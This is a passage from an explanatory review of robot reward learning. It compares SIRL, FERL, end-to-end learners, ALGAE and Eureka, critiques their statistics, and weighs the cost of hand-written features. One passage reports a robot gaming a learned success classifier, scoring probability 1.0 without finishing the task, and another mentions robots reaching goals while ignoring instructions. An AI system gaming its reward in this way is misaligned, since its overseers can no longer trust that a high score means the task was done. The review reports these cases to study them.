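People may dislike a motion but be unable to break the reason into features they can teach one by one. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes asking them which motions are similar instead. The robot shows three motions, and the person picks the two most alike. Two paths that keep the cup low and far from the laptop should count as similar, even if one goes left and the other right. The person does not say which motion is better, so the robot can reuse the answers for people who want different things.

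A neural network turns each motion into a short list of numbers, six in the experiments. These take the place of hand-written features. The distance d between two motions is the squared distance between their lists. If the person picks motions A and B as the similar pair and leaves out C, the loss is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + m, 0) + max(d(A, B) − d(B, C) + m, 0)

where m is a margin by which C should be further away. Suppose the network gives each motion a single number, 0 for A, 1 for B and 1.5 for C, and that m = 1. Then d(A, B) = 1, d(A, C) = 2.25 and d(B, C) = 0.25. The first part of the loss is 0, because C is already far enough from A. The second is 1 − 0.25 + 1 = 1.75, so training moves B towards A and away from C. Afterwards, the robot learns a reward on top of these numbers from ordinary preferences.

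The researchers first tested this with simulated people and a simulated arm. After 100 similarity answers, rewards built on the learned numbers were no better than guessing. After 1,000, they ranked new motions more accurately than rewards built on any of the alternatives, including networks first trained on 1,000 preferences. Networks with random parameters were often a better starting point than those first trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues think the preference-trained networks had learned misleading patterns.

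Ten people, most with technical backgrounds, then each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions. The network trained on all their similarity answers predicted the true features about twice as well as a random network. Rewards built on it also predicted each person's preferences better (p = 0.025), even when the researchers left out that person's similarity answers (p = 0.043). The benefit was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants changed their judgement when they viewed the motions from another angle, and some struggled to weigh one feature against the other.

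The experimenters had told participants that two features mattered, height above the table and distance from the laptop, so the study doesn't show that similarity questions can uncover a feature nobody has mentioned. The method's output is also harder to read than a feature list, because the learned numbers have no names. There were hints that the network had mixed height and laptop distance together, in which case an engineer could not check the weight on either one separately.

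### Features that people neglect

Two studies from 2026 deal with underspecified features rather than missing ones. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and moves past the laptop at a different distance each time. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but be unable to attend to everything at once.

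To describe such demonstrations, the researchers give every feature its own β:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + … + βₙθₙΦₙ(ξ))

If the person pays no attention to the laptop, its β is zero, and every weight on laptop distance makes the demonstrations equally probable. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help the robot choose among those weights.

The robot looks for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. Suppose three demonstrations pass the laptop at 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31 m. The variance is 0.0001, which suggests the person was keeping a particular distance. At 0.10, 0.35 and 0.60 m, the variance is 0.0625, so the person may have neglected the distance. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the researchers simulate demonstrations with and without attention to each feature and compare the observed variance with both. The robot then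 finds the most probable set of neglected features. Four features give 2⁴ = 16 possible sets and eight give 256, so a language model removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task before the search.

The robot then tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. It learns from these using a high β for the named feature and a low β for the others, and does the reverse for the original demonstrations. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this method generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features. The gain was smaller when people had neglected height, because motions that did well on the other features often happened to do well on height too.

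Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real arm. Before asking for three demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed the motion it had learned, or named the neglected feature. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's chosen motions, as a fraction of the range of true rewards. Quality rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its motion.

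Most of the benefit came from knowing how to interpret the demonstrations. When the robot named the feature but treated every demonstration alike, quality fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other two conditions. When the researchers applied the separate β values in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanations did change what people tried to do. Participants who were told the feature mostly reported emphasising it, whereas those who watched the robot's motion often misjudged which feature was the problem. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce participants' workload. Five people preferred having it named, five preferred watching the robot's motion, and two preferred no guidance.

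### Questions instead of more demonstrations

Someone who neglected a feature in their first demonstrations may struggle to demonstrate well the second time. In their later study, which used the simulated coffee task, Merker and colleagues therefore had the robot ask people to choose between motions. Before asking, the robot resets its belief about the neglected weights. Suppose the demonstrations suggest a weight of 0.3 for distance from the person, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The precision of that belief is 1/0.1² = 100, so only strong evidence would shift the estimate. The reset sets both the mean and the precision to zero, so the answers alone determine the weight.

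In simulation, this robot outperformed one that kept its original belief by an average of 11% after ten questions. The largest advantage was 31%, after four questions in a task where the robot carried a utensil past a person and a stove. The simulated person had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

In the user study, people reported a significantly lower workload when the robot explained what to look for (p = 0.002). The researchers also compared these participants with those who had given demonstrations in the earlier study. Answering questions was much less physically demanding than giving demonstrations (average ratings of 3.8 versus 31.7), but overall workload did not differ significantly (17.4 versus 24.2). These were two separate groups of 12, and some of the physical difference comes from answering questions on a screen instead of moving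 a real arm.

Both studies assume a list of candidate features that covers the task, and in both the researchers told the robot which feature people had neglected. If laptop distance is not on the list, the robot could ask about the wrong feature. Suppose people sometimes lift the cup over the laptop's open screen and sometimes carry it low around the side. The cup's height would vary a great deal, so the robot might ask how it should handle height. Even honest answers could not teach it about the laptop. People would first have to add laptop distance as a feature, perhaps with feature traces. The robot could then learn its weight by asking targeted questions. Neither study tested the two steps together.

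## Which approach learns an unexpected task better

Two groups of researchers tested what a robot learns when it lacks a feature, and reached opposite conclusions in papers published in 2022. Mehta and Losey found that their unified method, which learns the reward end to end, did better than FERL, while Bobu and colleagues found that FERL did better than a neural network that learns the reward end to end.

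### Nineteen corrections from a simulated teacher

Mehta and Losey paired a real six-joint arm with ten simulated humans. The arm had to move close to the table, avoid passing above a laptop, or keep a cup upright. In each task the reward depended on the distance to the goal and one other feature (height, distance to the laptop or the cup's angle). The robot started with both features, only the goal distance, or neither. It then received one demonstration and 19 corrections, and the researchers measured its regret after each input.

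Mehta and Losey compared the unified method with two others. A coactive learner adjusts the weights of the features it already has, on the assumption that no features are missing. FERL first learns any missing feature from feature traces, then adjusts the weights in the same way. To keep the comparison even, Mehta and Losey gave their own network the other robots' features as additional inputs.

The table compares the unified method's regret after all 20 inputs with that of each other method. "Lower" and "higher" mark significant differences (p < 0.05), and lower regret is better.

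| Features the robot starts with | Compared with | Close to table | Avoid laptop | Cup upright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Coactive learner | No significant difference (p = 0.788) | No significant difference (p = 0.117) | Higher |
| Both | FERL | No significant difference (p = 0.790) | Higher | Higher |
| Goal distance only | Coactive learner | No significant difference (p = 0.074) | Lower | Lower |
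| Goal distance only | FERL | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Neither | Coactive learner | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Neither | FERL | Lower | Lower | Lower |

When the robot started with both features, the network never did significantly better than a weighted sum, and it did worse at keeping the cup upright. The network had the raw state as well as the two features the other robots had, so it had to learn from 20 inputs to focus on the features. This is better evidence for a short feature list than the early experiments with pushes, which compared a robot that learned weights with one that could not learn.

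The laptop results with both features are odd. FERL has no features to add in that condition, and by Mehta and Losey's description it then works the same way as the coactive learner. Yet the unified method did significantly worse than FERL and not significantly worse than the coactive learner. The programs for FERL and the coactive learner may have differed in some detail, or ten simulated humans may be too few for stable results near the significance threshold. In a simple paired test with ten people, the average difference is significant only if it exceeds about 0.7 standard deviations of the individual differences.

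The coactive learner had goal distance as its only feature, so it treated every input as evidence about the goal. But it wasn't significantly worse than the unified method at moving close to the table, perhaps because an arm that heads straight for a goal on the table ends up near the table. FERL did significantly worse on that task, which is surprising because height above the table was one of the two features it learned well from only four traces in Bobu and colleagues' experiments.

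The bottom two rows are weaker evidence about which approach learns better. A coactive learner with no features has nothing to weight, so it was certain to fail. FERL had to learn even the distance to the goal from traces, although any designer who wrote features at all would probably have included that feature.

### Ten answers from 500 simulated humans

Mehta and Losey also tested their method with preferences, this time comparing it with DemPref, the Bayesian method that learns feature weights from demonstrations and then from questions. The robot was a seven-joint arm, and the true rewards depended on the arm's distance from a bowl, height above the table and distance from a ball. Each of 500 simulated humans had randomly chosen weights on these features, gave one demonstration and answered ten questions.

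The researchers tested DemPref with all three features and with only two. For the two-feature version, they left out each feature in turn and averaged the results. The unified method never had any of the features.

DemPref had significantly lower regret than the unified method when it had all three features. When one feature was missing, its regret was significantly higher than the unified method's, and its motions got worse as it received more answers, because it treated answers about the missing feature as evidence about the other two.

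The unified method had lower regret when its questions were chosen to be informative than when they were chosen randomly, and both versions did better than a robot that stopped after the demonstration. Neither did as well as DemPref when DemPref had the full list of features, so informative questions did not make up for having no features within ten answers.

The unified method's advantage over DemPref is more convincing because DemPref started with two of the three relevant features, while the unified method's network had to learn everything. But nobody taught DemPref the feature it lacked. The test is therefore evidence against keeping an incomplete list of features, but it doesn't show whether people should add the missing feature or abandon the list.

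The p-values don't indicate how large the differences were, because a paired test with 500 simulated humans can detect an average difference as small as about 0.09 standard deviations. The averages also combine simulated humans who cared a great deal about the missing feature with others who hardly cared about it. For those who hardly cared, a robot with the other two features could do nearly as well as one with all three.

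### FERL against deep inverse reinforcement learning

Bobu and colleagues used a real seven-joint arm and an expert teacher. In each of their three tasks, the true reward gave equal weight to two features, but the robot started with only one of them. The missing feature was closeness to the laptop, height above the table or closeness to a person, depending on the task. The robot also started with the cup's angle, which had zero weight in the true reward, so it had to learn to ignore the angle.

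FERL learned the missing feature from up to ten traces, then learned the weights from pushes. The other robot used deep IRL, which trained a network on up to ten demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues gave this network the known features too. They recorded demonstrations from varied starting positions. Some concentrated on the missing feature, some on the known one and some on both. Demonstrations averaged 61 states and traces averaged 31, so ten demonstrations provided about 610 states and ten traces about 310.

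The researchers measured how accurate a reward was by scaling it to run from 0 to 1 and averaging its squared error over 10,000 states from across the arm's reach. They also planned motions between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions and scored the motions with the true reward.

FERL learned more accurate rewards than deep IRL with every amount of data (p < .0001). Its rewards improved steadily with more traces, while deep IRL's did not improve consistently with more demonstrations. FERL's accuracy also depended less on which examples it received (p = .0254), and it produced better motions (p = .0001).

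The researchers then had both robots learn a whole reward from scratch.

| Features in the true reward | FERL's input | Deep IRL's input | Quality of motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above table | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations | About equal |
| Height, laptop | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations | Better with FERL |
| Height, laptop, person | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations | Better with FERL |

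FERL's rewards were again more accurate overall (p < .0001), although deep IRL learned the one-feature reward well with enough demonstrations. The evidence about motions is weaker. The two methods' motions did not differ significantly in the test covering all three tasks. Bobu and colleagues suspected that including the one-feature task obscured a difference, so they removed it and ran the test again. They report p = .0097 for the other two tasks, although the F statistic printed beside it corresponds to about .017. Both values are below .05, but the researchers decided to drop the task after seeing the results.

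Even with one feature missing, FERL's advantage was much smaller in the robot's motions than in its reward. In the reported statistics, the choice of method accounts for about 36% of the variation in reward error that the test's other factors leave unexplained, and about 2.5% of the corresponding variation in motion quality.

The test of motions also rests on less independent data than its p-value suggests. It treats 600 motions (three tasks, two methods and 100 pairs of positions) as independent, but Bobu and colleagues appear to have trained each method only once per task for this measure. A bad training run would affect all 100 of its motions. The test is therefore good evidence that these particular rewards produced different motions, but weaker evidence that newly trained rewards would.

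### Accuracy everywhere and success on one task

Mehta and Losey measured regret on the task the simulated human was teaching, while Bobu and colleagues measured the reward across the arm's whole reach. A learner can do better on the first measure and worse on the second.

Suppose an experimenter tests 100 states, 10 of which lie along routes the robot might take in the taught task. An end-to-end learner's reward is wrong by 0.05 in those 10 states and by 0.4 in the other 90. The reward of a robot with a learned feature is wrong by 0.15 in all 100.

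| | Error near the taught routes | Error elsewhere | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end learner | 0.05 | 0.40 | (10 × 0.0025 + 90 × 0.16) / 100 ≈ 0.144 |
| Learned feature | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |

The learned feature's mean squared error is less than one-sixth of the end-to-end learner's, but it can still lead the robot to choose a worse route. If the better of two routes in the taught task has a true reward 0.2 higher per state, the end-to-end learner always picks it, because its error of at most 0.05 on each route can change the gap by at most 0.1. The robot with the learned feature can misjudge the gap by up to 0.3, so it may pick the worse route and have higher regret.

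This could explain part of the disagreement. People correct the robot where it has just gone wrong, and Mehta and Losey then measured regret on that same task. Nineteen such corrections provide a lot of evidence about the motions that determine the trained network's regret, but perhaps very little about the rest of the table.

The 19 corrections can't be the whole explanation, because FERL received them too. One possible reason they helped FERL less is that it learns its feature first and afterwards changes only the weights. Suppose the traces for height all stop 10 cm above the table, and the network gives every lower position the same value. Then no weight on that feature can make the arm prefer 5 cm to 10 cm, however many corrections follow. A network that keeps training on the corrections could still learn that preference. Mehta and Losey don't report how closely FERL's features matched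 the true ones, so it is unclear whether anything like this happened.

### Two different end-to-end learners

The two groups also meant different things by end-to-end reward learning. Bobu and colleagues' network learned only from demonstrations. The unified method learned from a demonstration and 19 corrections in one test, and from a demonstration and ten preferences in the other.

This probably matters a great deal, because in Mehta and Losey's first simulation the unified method lost its advantage when it had only demonstrations to learn from. So Bobu and colleagues confirmed the claim they set out to test, that traces are more useful than demonstrations alone, but they did not show that FERL would beat a network that people can correct.

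The networks also train differently. Deep IRL compares each demonstration with the best motion under the reward learned so far, and that motion may be very different from the demonstration. The unified method compares each demonstration with slightly deformed copies of that demonstration. Neither group tested both training methods on the same inputs, so nobody knows how much of the unified method's success comes from its training method and how much from the corrections.

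Both groups wrote true rewards that depend on a few features. That suits a weighted sum, and it helps FERL once it has learned the missing feature well. A real person's wishes may be harder to break down this way. For instance, someone may not mind the cup passing near the laptop as long as it is low and moving slowly. A weighted sum of closeness, height and speed can't express that condition.

### Were the comparisons fair?

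Each group's own method came out ahead. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers know how to get good results from a method they designed and may be less skilled with someone else's. Bobu and colleagues say they tried a few settings and used the ones that worked best for each method, without extensive tuning.

The main difficulty in Mehta and Losey's test with corrections is that they describe FERL's input in two ways. They say in the procedure that the simulated human gives ten traces for each missing feature before the 20 inputs begin, but in the results they say that FERL tries to learn the missing feature from the first four interactions.

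| | Extra traces, one feature missing | Extra traces, two missing | Inputs left for learning weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account in the procedure | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Account in the results | None, if the four interactions are among the 20 | Unclear | 16, if one feature is missing |

If the first account is right, FERL received 30 inputs when one feature was missing and the unified method received 20, so the unified method did better with fewer inputs. If the second is right, FERL had fewer than half the traces that Bobu and colleagues used for their main tests of motions. That would be a harder test for FERL, but it wouldn't explain the result for height, which FERL had learned well from four traces. The first account is probably correct, because it is more detailed and Mehta and Losey state it twice.

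The quality of the traces matters as well as the number. Bobu and colleagues spread out the traces' starting positions and limited the network's inputs. Someone who followed the published algorithm without these precautions could easily get worse features than they did. Mehta and Losey don't describe where their simulated traces started or which parts of the state FERL received.

Bobu and colleagues' comparison has a different weakness. They gave deep IRL more states than FERL, but a state in a trace is more informative about the missing feature than a state in a demonstration, because the person chose the trace to teach that feature. The 10,000 test states also include many bad ones, such as those directly above the laptop, which traces cover and good demonstrations avoid. The accuracy measure therefore includes places where FERL had training data and deep IRL mostly had none. Covering bad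 states is an advantage of traces if the robot will ever have to compare bad states with each other, but it matters less when a safe route is available and the robot only has to find it.

### How far simulated humans can stand in for people

Simulated humans work well for checking a mechanism. DemPref's motions got worse with more answers because it infers the reward using a list of features that lacks the relevant one, and the same error could occur with answers from real people.

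Simulated humans are less reliable for deciding which method is better, because the program that gives the feedback has to follow some model of people, and that model may suit one method more than another. Mehta and Losey's simulated teachers gave corrections that optimised the true reward. The unified method assumes that corrections do this, whereas a coactive learner only needs them to improve on the robot's plan. A real person who moves the cup only halfway to where they want it would mislead the unified method more, but tests with simulated corrections do not show this difference.

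DemPref had a similar advantage in the preference test. The simulated humans' preferences were exact weighted sums of the three features on its full list, so the version with all three features could model those preferences perfectly.

Neither group has tested the whole process with ordinary people. Mehta and Losey's study with 15 participants compared only methods without hand-specified features. Bobu and colleagues had 12 novices teach the features with a mouse and an expert teach the weights. Deep IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm, which gave it better data.

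When the robot was missing one feature but had an exact version of the other relevant one, FERL learned more accurate rewards than deep IRL (p < .0001), even with the novices' features. When the robot had to build the whole reward from features the novices had taught, all of which contained errors, the two methods did not differ significantly. Bobu and colleagues expect that people would teach better features by guiding a real arm.

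There is some evidence that one roughly taught feature is better than none, but little that untrained people could build a good reward entirely from features they teach.

### Comparisons since 2022

Nobody appears to have tested the unified method against FERL again. The closest later comparison is in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), which Bobu co-wrote, so it isn't an independent check. Its method, ALGAE, uses a language model to compare the person's demonstration with the robot's best current motion and identify a feature that explains the difference. The language model then writes code for that feature, the robot learns how much weight to give it, and the process repeats until the robot's motion is close enough to the demonstration.

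The experiments, all on a simulated arm, compared ALGAE with a robot that learned its reward directly from a state of 97 numbers. After training, the experiments changed either the goal or the position of the relevant object. In the table, a score of 1 is the best possible motion by the true reward and 0 is the worst.

| Task | New goal: ALGAE | New goal: raw state | New goal: random motion | Moved object: ALGAE | Moved object: raw state | Moved object: random motion |
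|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid laptop | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Close to table | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Cup upright | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Avoid person | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

ALGAE did better in every column than the robot that learned from the raw state, and by a wide margin for the laptop. But that robot was a weak baseline, since it did about as well as one that picked its motions at random. Peng and colleagues otherwise use rewards that are weighted sums. If they did so here, the robot could not have represented the distance to a laptop, because no weighted sum of coordinates gives a distance. The experiment also had only three random seeds, and ALGAE used the true features to decide when to stop adding new ones. The results support adding features over a poor way of learning from the raw state,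 but they are little evidence about the unified method.

Ngui and colleagues tested FERL independently in 2026, but didn't compare it with an end-to-end reward learner. They made traces by moving a virtual arm, and FERL and the three other models they tried all learned from these traces to avoid a laptop. This makes it less likely that FERL did worse on Mehta and Losey's laptop task because the feature is too hard to learn from traces. A more plausible cause is how Mehta and Losey produced the traces or learned the weights.

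FERL failed in a harder case, where the arm had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. It learned the same feature for open and closed cups because its inputs did not include whether the cup was open. An end-to-end learner with those inputs would have the same problem.

Even a good learned feature can stop fitting when someone moves an object. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a simulated arm with this problem. When none of its features explains a push, the arm shifts both its planned path and the corrected path back to where the object used to be. If a feature would have explained the push there, the arm updates that feature to follow the object to its new position. Bobu and colleagues' reward tests don't cover this problem, because they involved new arm positions and their laptop feature was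 the version they had tested with the laptop in a familiar place.

The 2026 simulations by Merker and colleagues use the same four features (laptop, table, person and cup), but they deal with neglected features rather than missing ones.

### An experiment that could settle it

To find out why the 2022 results conflict, researchers would need to train both methods on the same robot, with the same raw state and the same teachers. The comparison should include at least FERL, the unified method, deep IRL from demonstrations only, and a robot given the complete feature list, which would show the best performance the others could be expected to reach. Each teacher would spend the same number of minutes with each learner, including time spent on traces.

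The teachers should be people who have never used the methods. The experimenters would show them a motion that goes wrong and let them work out how to correct it, without telling them which feature is missing. Each method's developers would set it up and finalize its settings before seeing any results.

The experimenters would then measure every trained robot's regret on the taught task, its regret with new starts, new goals and a moved laptop, and the accuracy of its reward across the arm's reach. Before testing FERL's motions, they would check how well it had learned the missing feature. The results would differ depending on which of the possible explanations is correct.

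| If the conflict comes mainly from | The experiment should find |
|---|---|
| The measures | The unified method does better on the taught task, and FERL does better in new scenes |
| The choice of end-to-end learner | The unified method does at least as well as FERL on all three measures, and deep IRL does worse |
| Poor traces in Mehta and Losey's test | FERL does better whenever its learned feature is accurate, even on the taught task |
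| Simulated teachers | The unified method does better with simulated corrections, but loses its advantage with real ones |

Several of these explanations could be partly right, so the experimenters should also vary the inputs separately. They could train deep IRL on corrections as well as demonstrations, or let the unified method use a feature that FERL has learned. Mehta and Losey's network already accepts extra features, so combining it with FERL would need little new engineering. If the combination did better than either method alone, the choice between adding features and learning end to end would matter less than it seems to now.

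The study would need more participants than the earlier ones. If each person taught the robot with both methods, about 34 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a standard deviation between the methods.

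## What features and data cost, and whether pretrained models change the price

Which approach takes less human time depends partly on whose time you count. An experiment that gave every learner the same teaching time would count only the teachers' time. It would leave out the time engineers spend on features and sensors before anyone buys the robot, and the time other people may have spent recording data that a network depends on.

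### What one feature costs

Designers can program a feature for "keep the cup away from the laptop" only if they already know that the cup's distance from the laptop matters. Most people would think of laptops, but fewer would foresee an owner who dislikes having coffee carried over sheet music, and the company might learn about that only from a complaint.

Writing the function can take a single line:

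φ(s) = max(0, 0.3 − d)

Here d is the horizontal distance in metres from the cup to the centre of the laptop. The feature is 0.3 when the cup is directly above the centre and falls to zero 30 cm away, so a negative weight makes the robot keep the cup away from the laptop.

Getting that line right takes longer. Suppose the laptop is 36 cm wide and 25 cm deep. A path just outside the 30 cm circle clears the middle of the front edge by 17.5 cm but a corner by only 8 cm, because the corner is 22 cm from the centre. Designers could measure d from the nearest edge instead. The robot would then need the laptop's size and orientation, and the designers would have to choose a new margin and run the arm again to check the result.

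Bobu and colleagues call this work time-consuming trial and error, especially for complex features. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about whole rewards written by hand, which they call brittle. Neither group says how long the work takes, so the hours in the calculation below are assumptions.

The robot also has to find the laptop. A simulator supplies the laptop's position directly, but a real robot needs a camera, a program that recognises laptops, and a calibration that converts positions in the image into positions the arm can use. If the calibration is off by 5 cm, the 8 cm gap at the corner may shrink to 3 cm. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) mentions earlier projects that used thermal cameras to track fluids and purpose-built vision systems to track objects. It describes having to repeat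 such work for every new task as a significant bottleneck.

The one-line function works in any house where the robot knows the laptop's position, but the recognition program may fail in different lighting, and someone has to recalibrate the camera if it moves. An owner who wants the cup kept away from a tablet needs a robot that can recognise tablets, but the function stays the same. For simple features like this one, sensing may well take more work than writing the function.

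Designers who use end-to-end learning may still need a program that recognizes objects. Mehta and Losey's network, for example, takes object positions as input, so designers don't have to write a feature function, but they do need a recognition program to supply the positions. A network that learns from camera images can work without either.

### What end-to-end learning costs

End-to-end learning requires the person's teaching time, the computer's training time and any practice the robot needs. Mehta and Losey's participants needed roughly ten minutes per task, but they taught the robot in a single scene. Somebody also has to move the laptop between demonstrations, or the robot may learn to avoid that part of the table rather than the laptop itself. They can change the cup and the starting position at the same time, so the number of demonstrations needn't multiply, but rearranging the table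 takes time.

Collecting a larger dataset can take hours. If each of the 1,200 demonstrations in the Masked IRL experiment lasted 15 seconds, the experts spent five hours moving the arm, not counting the time between demonstrations.

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), by Singh and others, is an early attempt to reduce the human effort needed for robots to learn by trial and error. A person supplies photographs of the finished task, and a network learns to distinguish them from other images. The reward is the network's estimate of the probability of success.

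A simple version of this idea fails because the robot can find images that the network wrongly classifies as success. Singh describes a robot that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. It moved its arm in a way that did not appear in the network's training images, and the network gave a success probability of 1.0 although the object was not on the marker. The researchers first tried repeatedly retraining the network with images from the robot's own attempts as examples of failure. That worked, but it required thousands of photographs of success. In the final version, the robot also selects a few of its own images and asks the person whether they show success.

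This reduced the human input to about 80 photographs and between 25 and 75 answers. Learning to push a mug onto a coaster took slightly over an hour of robot time and 25 answers. Putting a book into an empty slot on a shelf and draping a cloth over a box each took less than four hours. If a photograph takes ten seconds and an answer five, a person spends 80 × 10 + 75 × 5 = 1,175 seconds, or about 20 minutes, on the most demanding case. If somebody has to watch the arm while it practises, the time is closer to four hours.

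Singh and his co-workers compared the cloth result with a hand-written reward for moving the gripper towards its goal position. With that reward, the robot moved in a straight line and failed to drape the cloth. This was a weak baseline because the reward did not measure the cloth at all. A better one would have needed some way to detect wrinkles, which illustrates why hand-written rewards can take a lot of work to build.

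Photographs of a finished task would not teach a robot to avoid the laptop. A cup on a coaster looks the same whether the robot carried it over the laptop or around it.

### Who pays, and after how many tasks

| Approach | Who pays | When | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features specified in advance | Designers | Before deployment | Functions, sensing and testing |
| End-to-end learning | Owners or data collectors | For each new task, or in advance for a large dataset | Varied human input, training and robot practice |
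| Teaching missing features | Owners | When the robot lacks a feature | Feature traces, about ten for most features |

A company can spread its designers' time over every robot it sells, whereas owners who teach a network from scratch each spend their own time on it. Suppose designers spend F minutes on features, after which an owner needs f minutes to teach each task. With end-to-end learning, the owner needs e minutes per task. Features cost less in total once the number of tasks n satisfies

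n > F / (e − f)

Suppose designers spend two hours finding out which feature matters and four hours writing and tuning it, so the design time F is 360 minutes. Teaching a task then takes two minutes with the feature, compared with ten with a network. The feature saves time overall after 360 / (10 − 2) = 45 tasks. If 1,000 households each teach one task, the total is 360 + 2,000 = 2,360 minutes with the feature and 10,000 with a network.

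This leaves out the time to build the program that locates the laptop, because both robots need that program. If a network could learn from camera images in the same ten minutes, its robot would not need the program, so the time to build it would count toward F. If that time were ten hours, F would rise to 960 minutes and the break-even point to 120 tasks.

Unexpected tasks can change the answer completely. If a fraction q of tasks each need a new feature that takes g minutes to add, the condition becomes

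n > F / (e − f − qg)

Suppose one task in five needs a new feature. If an engineer spends four hours on each feature, qg is 0.2 × 240 = 48 minutes per task. The features save only eight minutes per task, so they never make up for the time spent building them. If the owner can teach each feature in five minutes with traces, qg is one minute, and the break-even point rises from 45 tasks to about 51.

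All of these times except the ten minutes are invented. The calculation also assumes that an engineer's minute is worth as much as an owner's, that both methods learn equally good rewards, and that each new feature is useful for only one task. If many owners want the same new feature, an engineer's four hours of work may be worthwhile.

### Features proposed by a language model

A language model could write the function in seconds and might also suggest that distance from the laptop matters. ALGAE, the 2024 method that Peng and colleagues compared with learning from the raw state, uses a language model to do both.

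To find a missing feature, ALGAE prompts GPT-4o with the person's demonstration, the robot's best current motion, a description of the scene, and a list of the existing features. For the arm, each motion is a table of 21 time steps with 97 numbers per step. If the robot's plan crosses the laptop and the demonstration goes around it, a sensible feature to suggest is the horizontal distance to the laptop.

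The robot repeats this step until its motion is close enough to the demonstration. Adding features one at a time should keep the list short.

Peng and colleagues tested whether this loop helps by comparing ALGAE with two simpler uses of a language model. In one, the model proposed all the features at once from a description of the task, and the robot learned the weights. In the other, the model proposed both the features and the weights. The table gives the results for the simulated arm after the goal or the relevant object had moved. Scores range from 0 for the worst possible motion to 1 for the best.

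| Task | Change | ALGAE | Model proposes features | Model proposes features and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid laptop | New goal | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Avoid laptop | Moved object | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Close to table | New goal | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Close to table | Moved object | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Cup upright | New goal | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Cup upright | Moved object | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
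| Avoid person | New goal | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Avoid person | Moved object | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The loop helped most with the laptop. It made no clear difference when the robot had to avoid a person, although the article says ALGAE did better on every feature. In simple grid worlds, where an agent had to avoid a stove, avoid lava or find water, ALGAE scored at least 0.99 and the other two methods scored between 0.72 and 0.90. The language model tended to propose many irrelevant features when it had no demonstration to explain.

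The researchers also tried ALGAE on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. A person steered it through three demonstrations of each task: fetching a watering can, watering a plant from the right height, and carrying a wet rag without passing over a textbook. ALGAE again outperformed the method in which the language model chose everything, by a wider margin than in simulation. The room contained more objects, and the language model had written features for many that didn't matter. Each task had only three test scenes, and the researchers restricted the robot to safe positions.

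ALGAE reduced the work of writing features much more than the work of sensing. The arm's state already contained the laptop's position. The prompt named the laptop and the person, gave their coordinates, and described the cup as fragile and likely to slip. In three of the four tasks, the missing feature was the distance to the laptop, the person or the table, so the model had few candidates to choose from. Spot got its list of objects from its cameras and image-recognition software, which is closer to what a household robot would need.

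ALGAE used the true features to determine when to stop in simulation. A home robot would also lack these, so the owner would have to watch the robot and say whether it had learned what they wanted. Peng and colleagues add that the method works only when the language model's predictions match what the person wants. It should therefore work better for a common preference about laptops than for an unusual one about sheet music.

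### Reward code from Eureka onwards

Language models can also write the entire reward. Eureka, a system from 2023, gives a language model a simulator's source code and a description of the task. The model writes several reward programs, and a simulated robot trains with each. The model then receives a summary of the training results and writes better programs. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

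The programs take little effort to write but a lot of compute to test. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) notes that each round of Eureka requires full training runs with thousands of updates. Its own method revises the robot's control code after a single attempt, which is much faster but limits its best performance on tasks that benefit from long training. Eureka tries 16 programs per round by default, and *RF-Agent* (2026) used that setting when it reran Eureka to compare it with its own search method. Even the small version in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) trained four candidates from scratch, each with 4,096 parallel simulations and 2,250 training iterations.

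Eureka's successors are designed to use this computing time more efficiently. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes R*, a 2025 method that creates a quarter of its candidate rewards by inserting part of one earlier reward into another, without calling the language model. R* also has the language model write programs that compare pieces of motion, then adjusts the numbers in each reward to fit those comparisons. In another method the paper describes, the robots trained on different candidate rewards learn from one shared store of experience instead of each starting from nothing.

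In 2026, one group found that a coarse measure such as the success rate can produce robots that reach the goal but ignore the instruction. Such a measure would count a cup that arrives safely as a success even if the robot carried it over the laptop. The group therefore scored images from the robot's attempts against a list of subtasks. Reward programs also normally use a fixed set of observations, so another group that year had the language model choose the observations along with the reward. That could help if a simulator tracks the laptop's position but doesn't pass it to the reward, but it would not help a real robot that can't detect laptops.

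### Reward models trained on robot video

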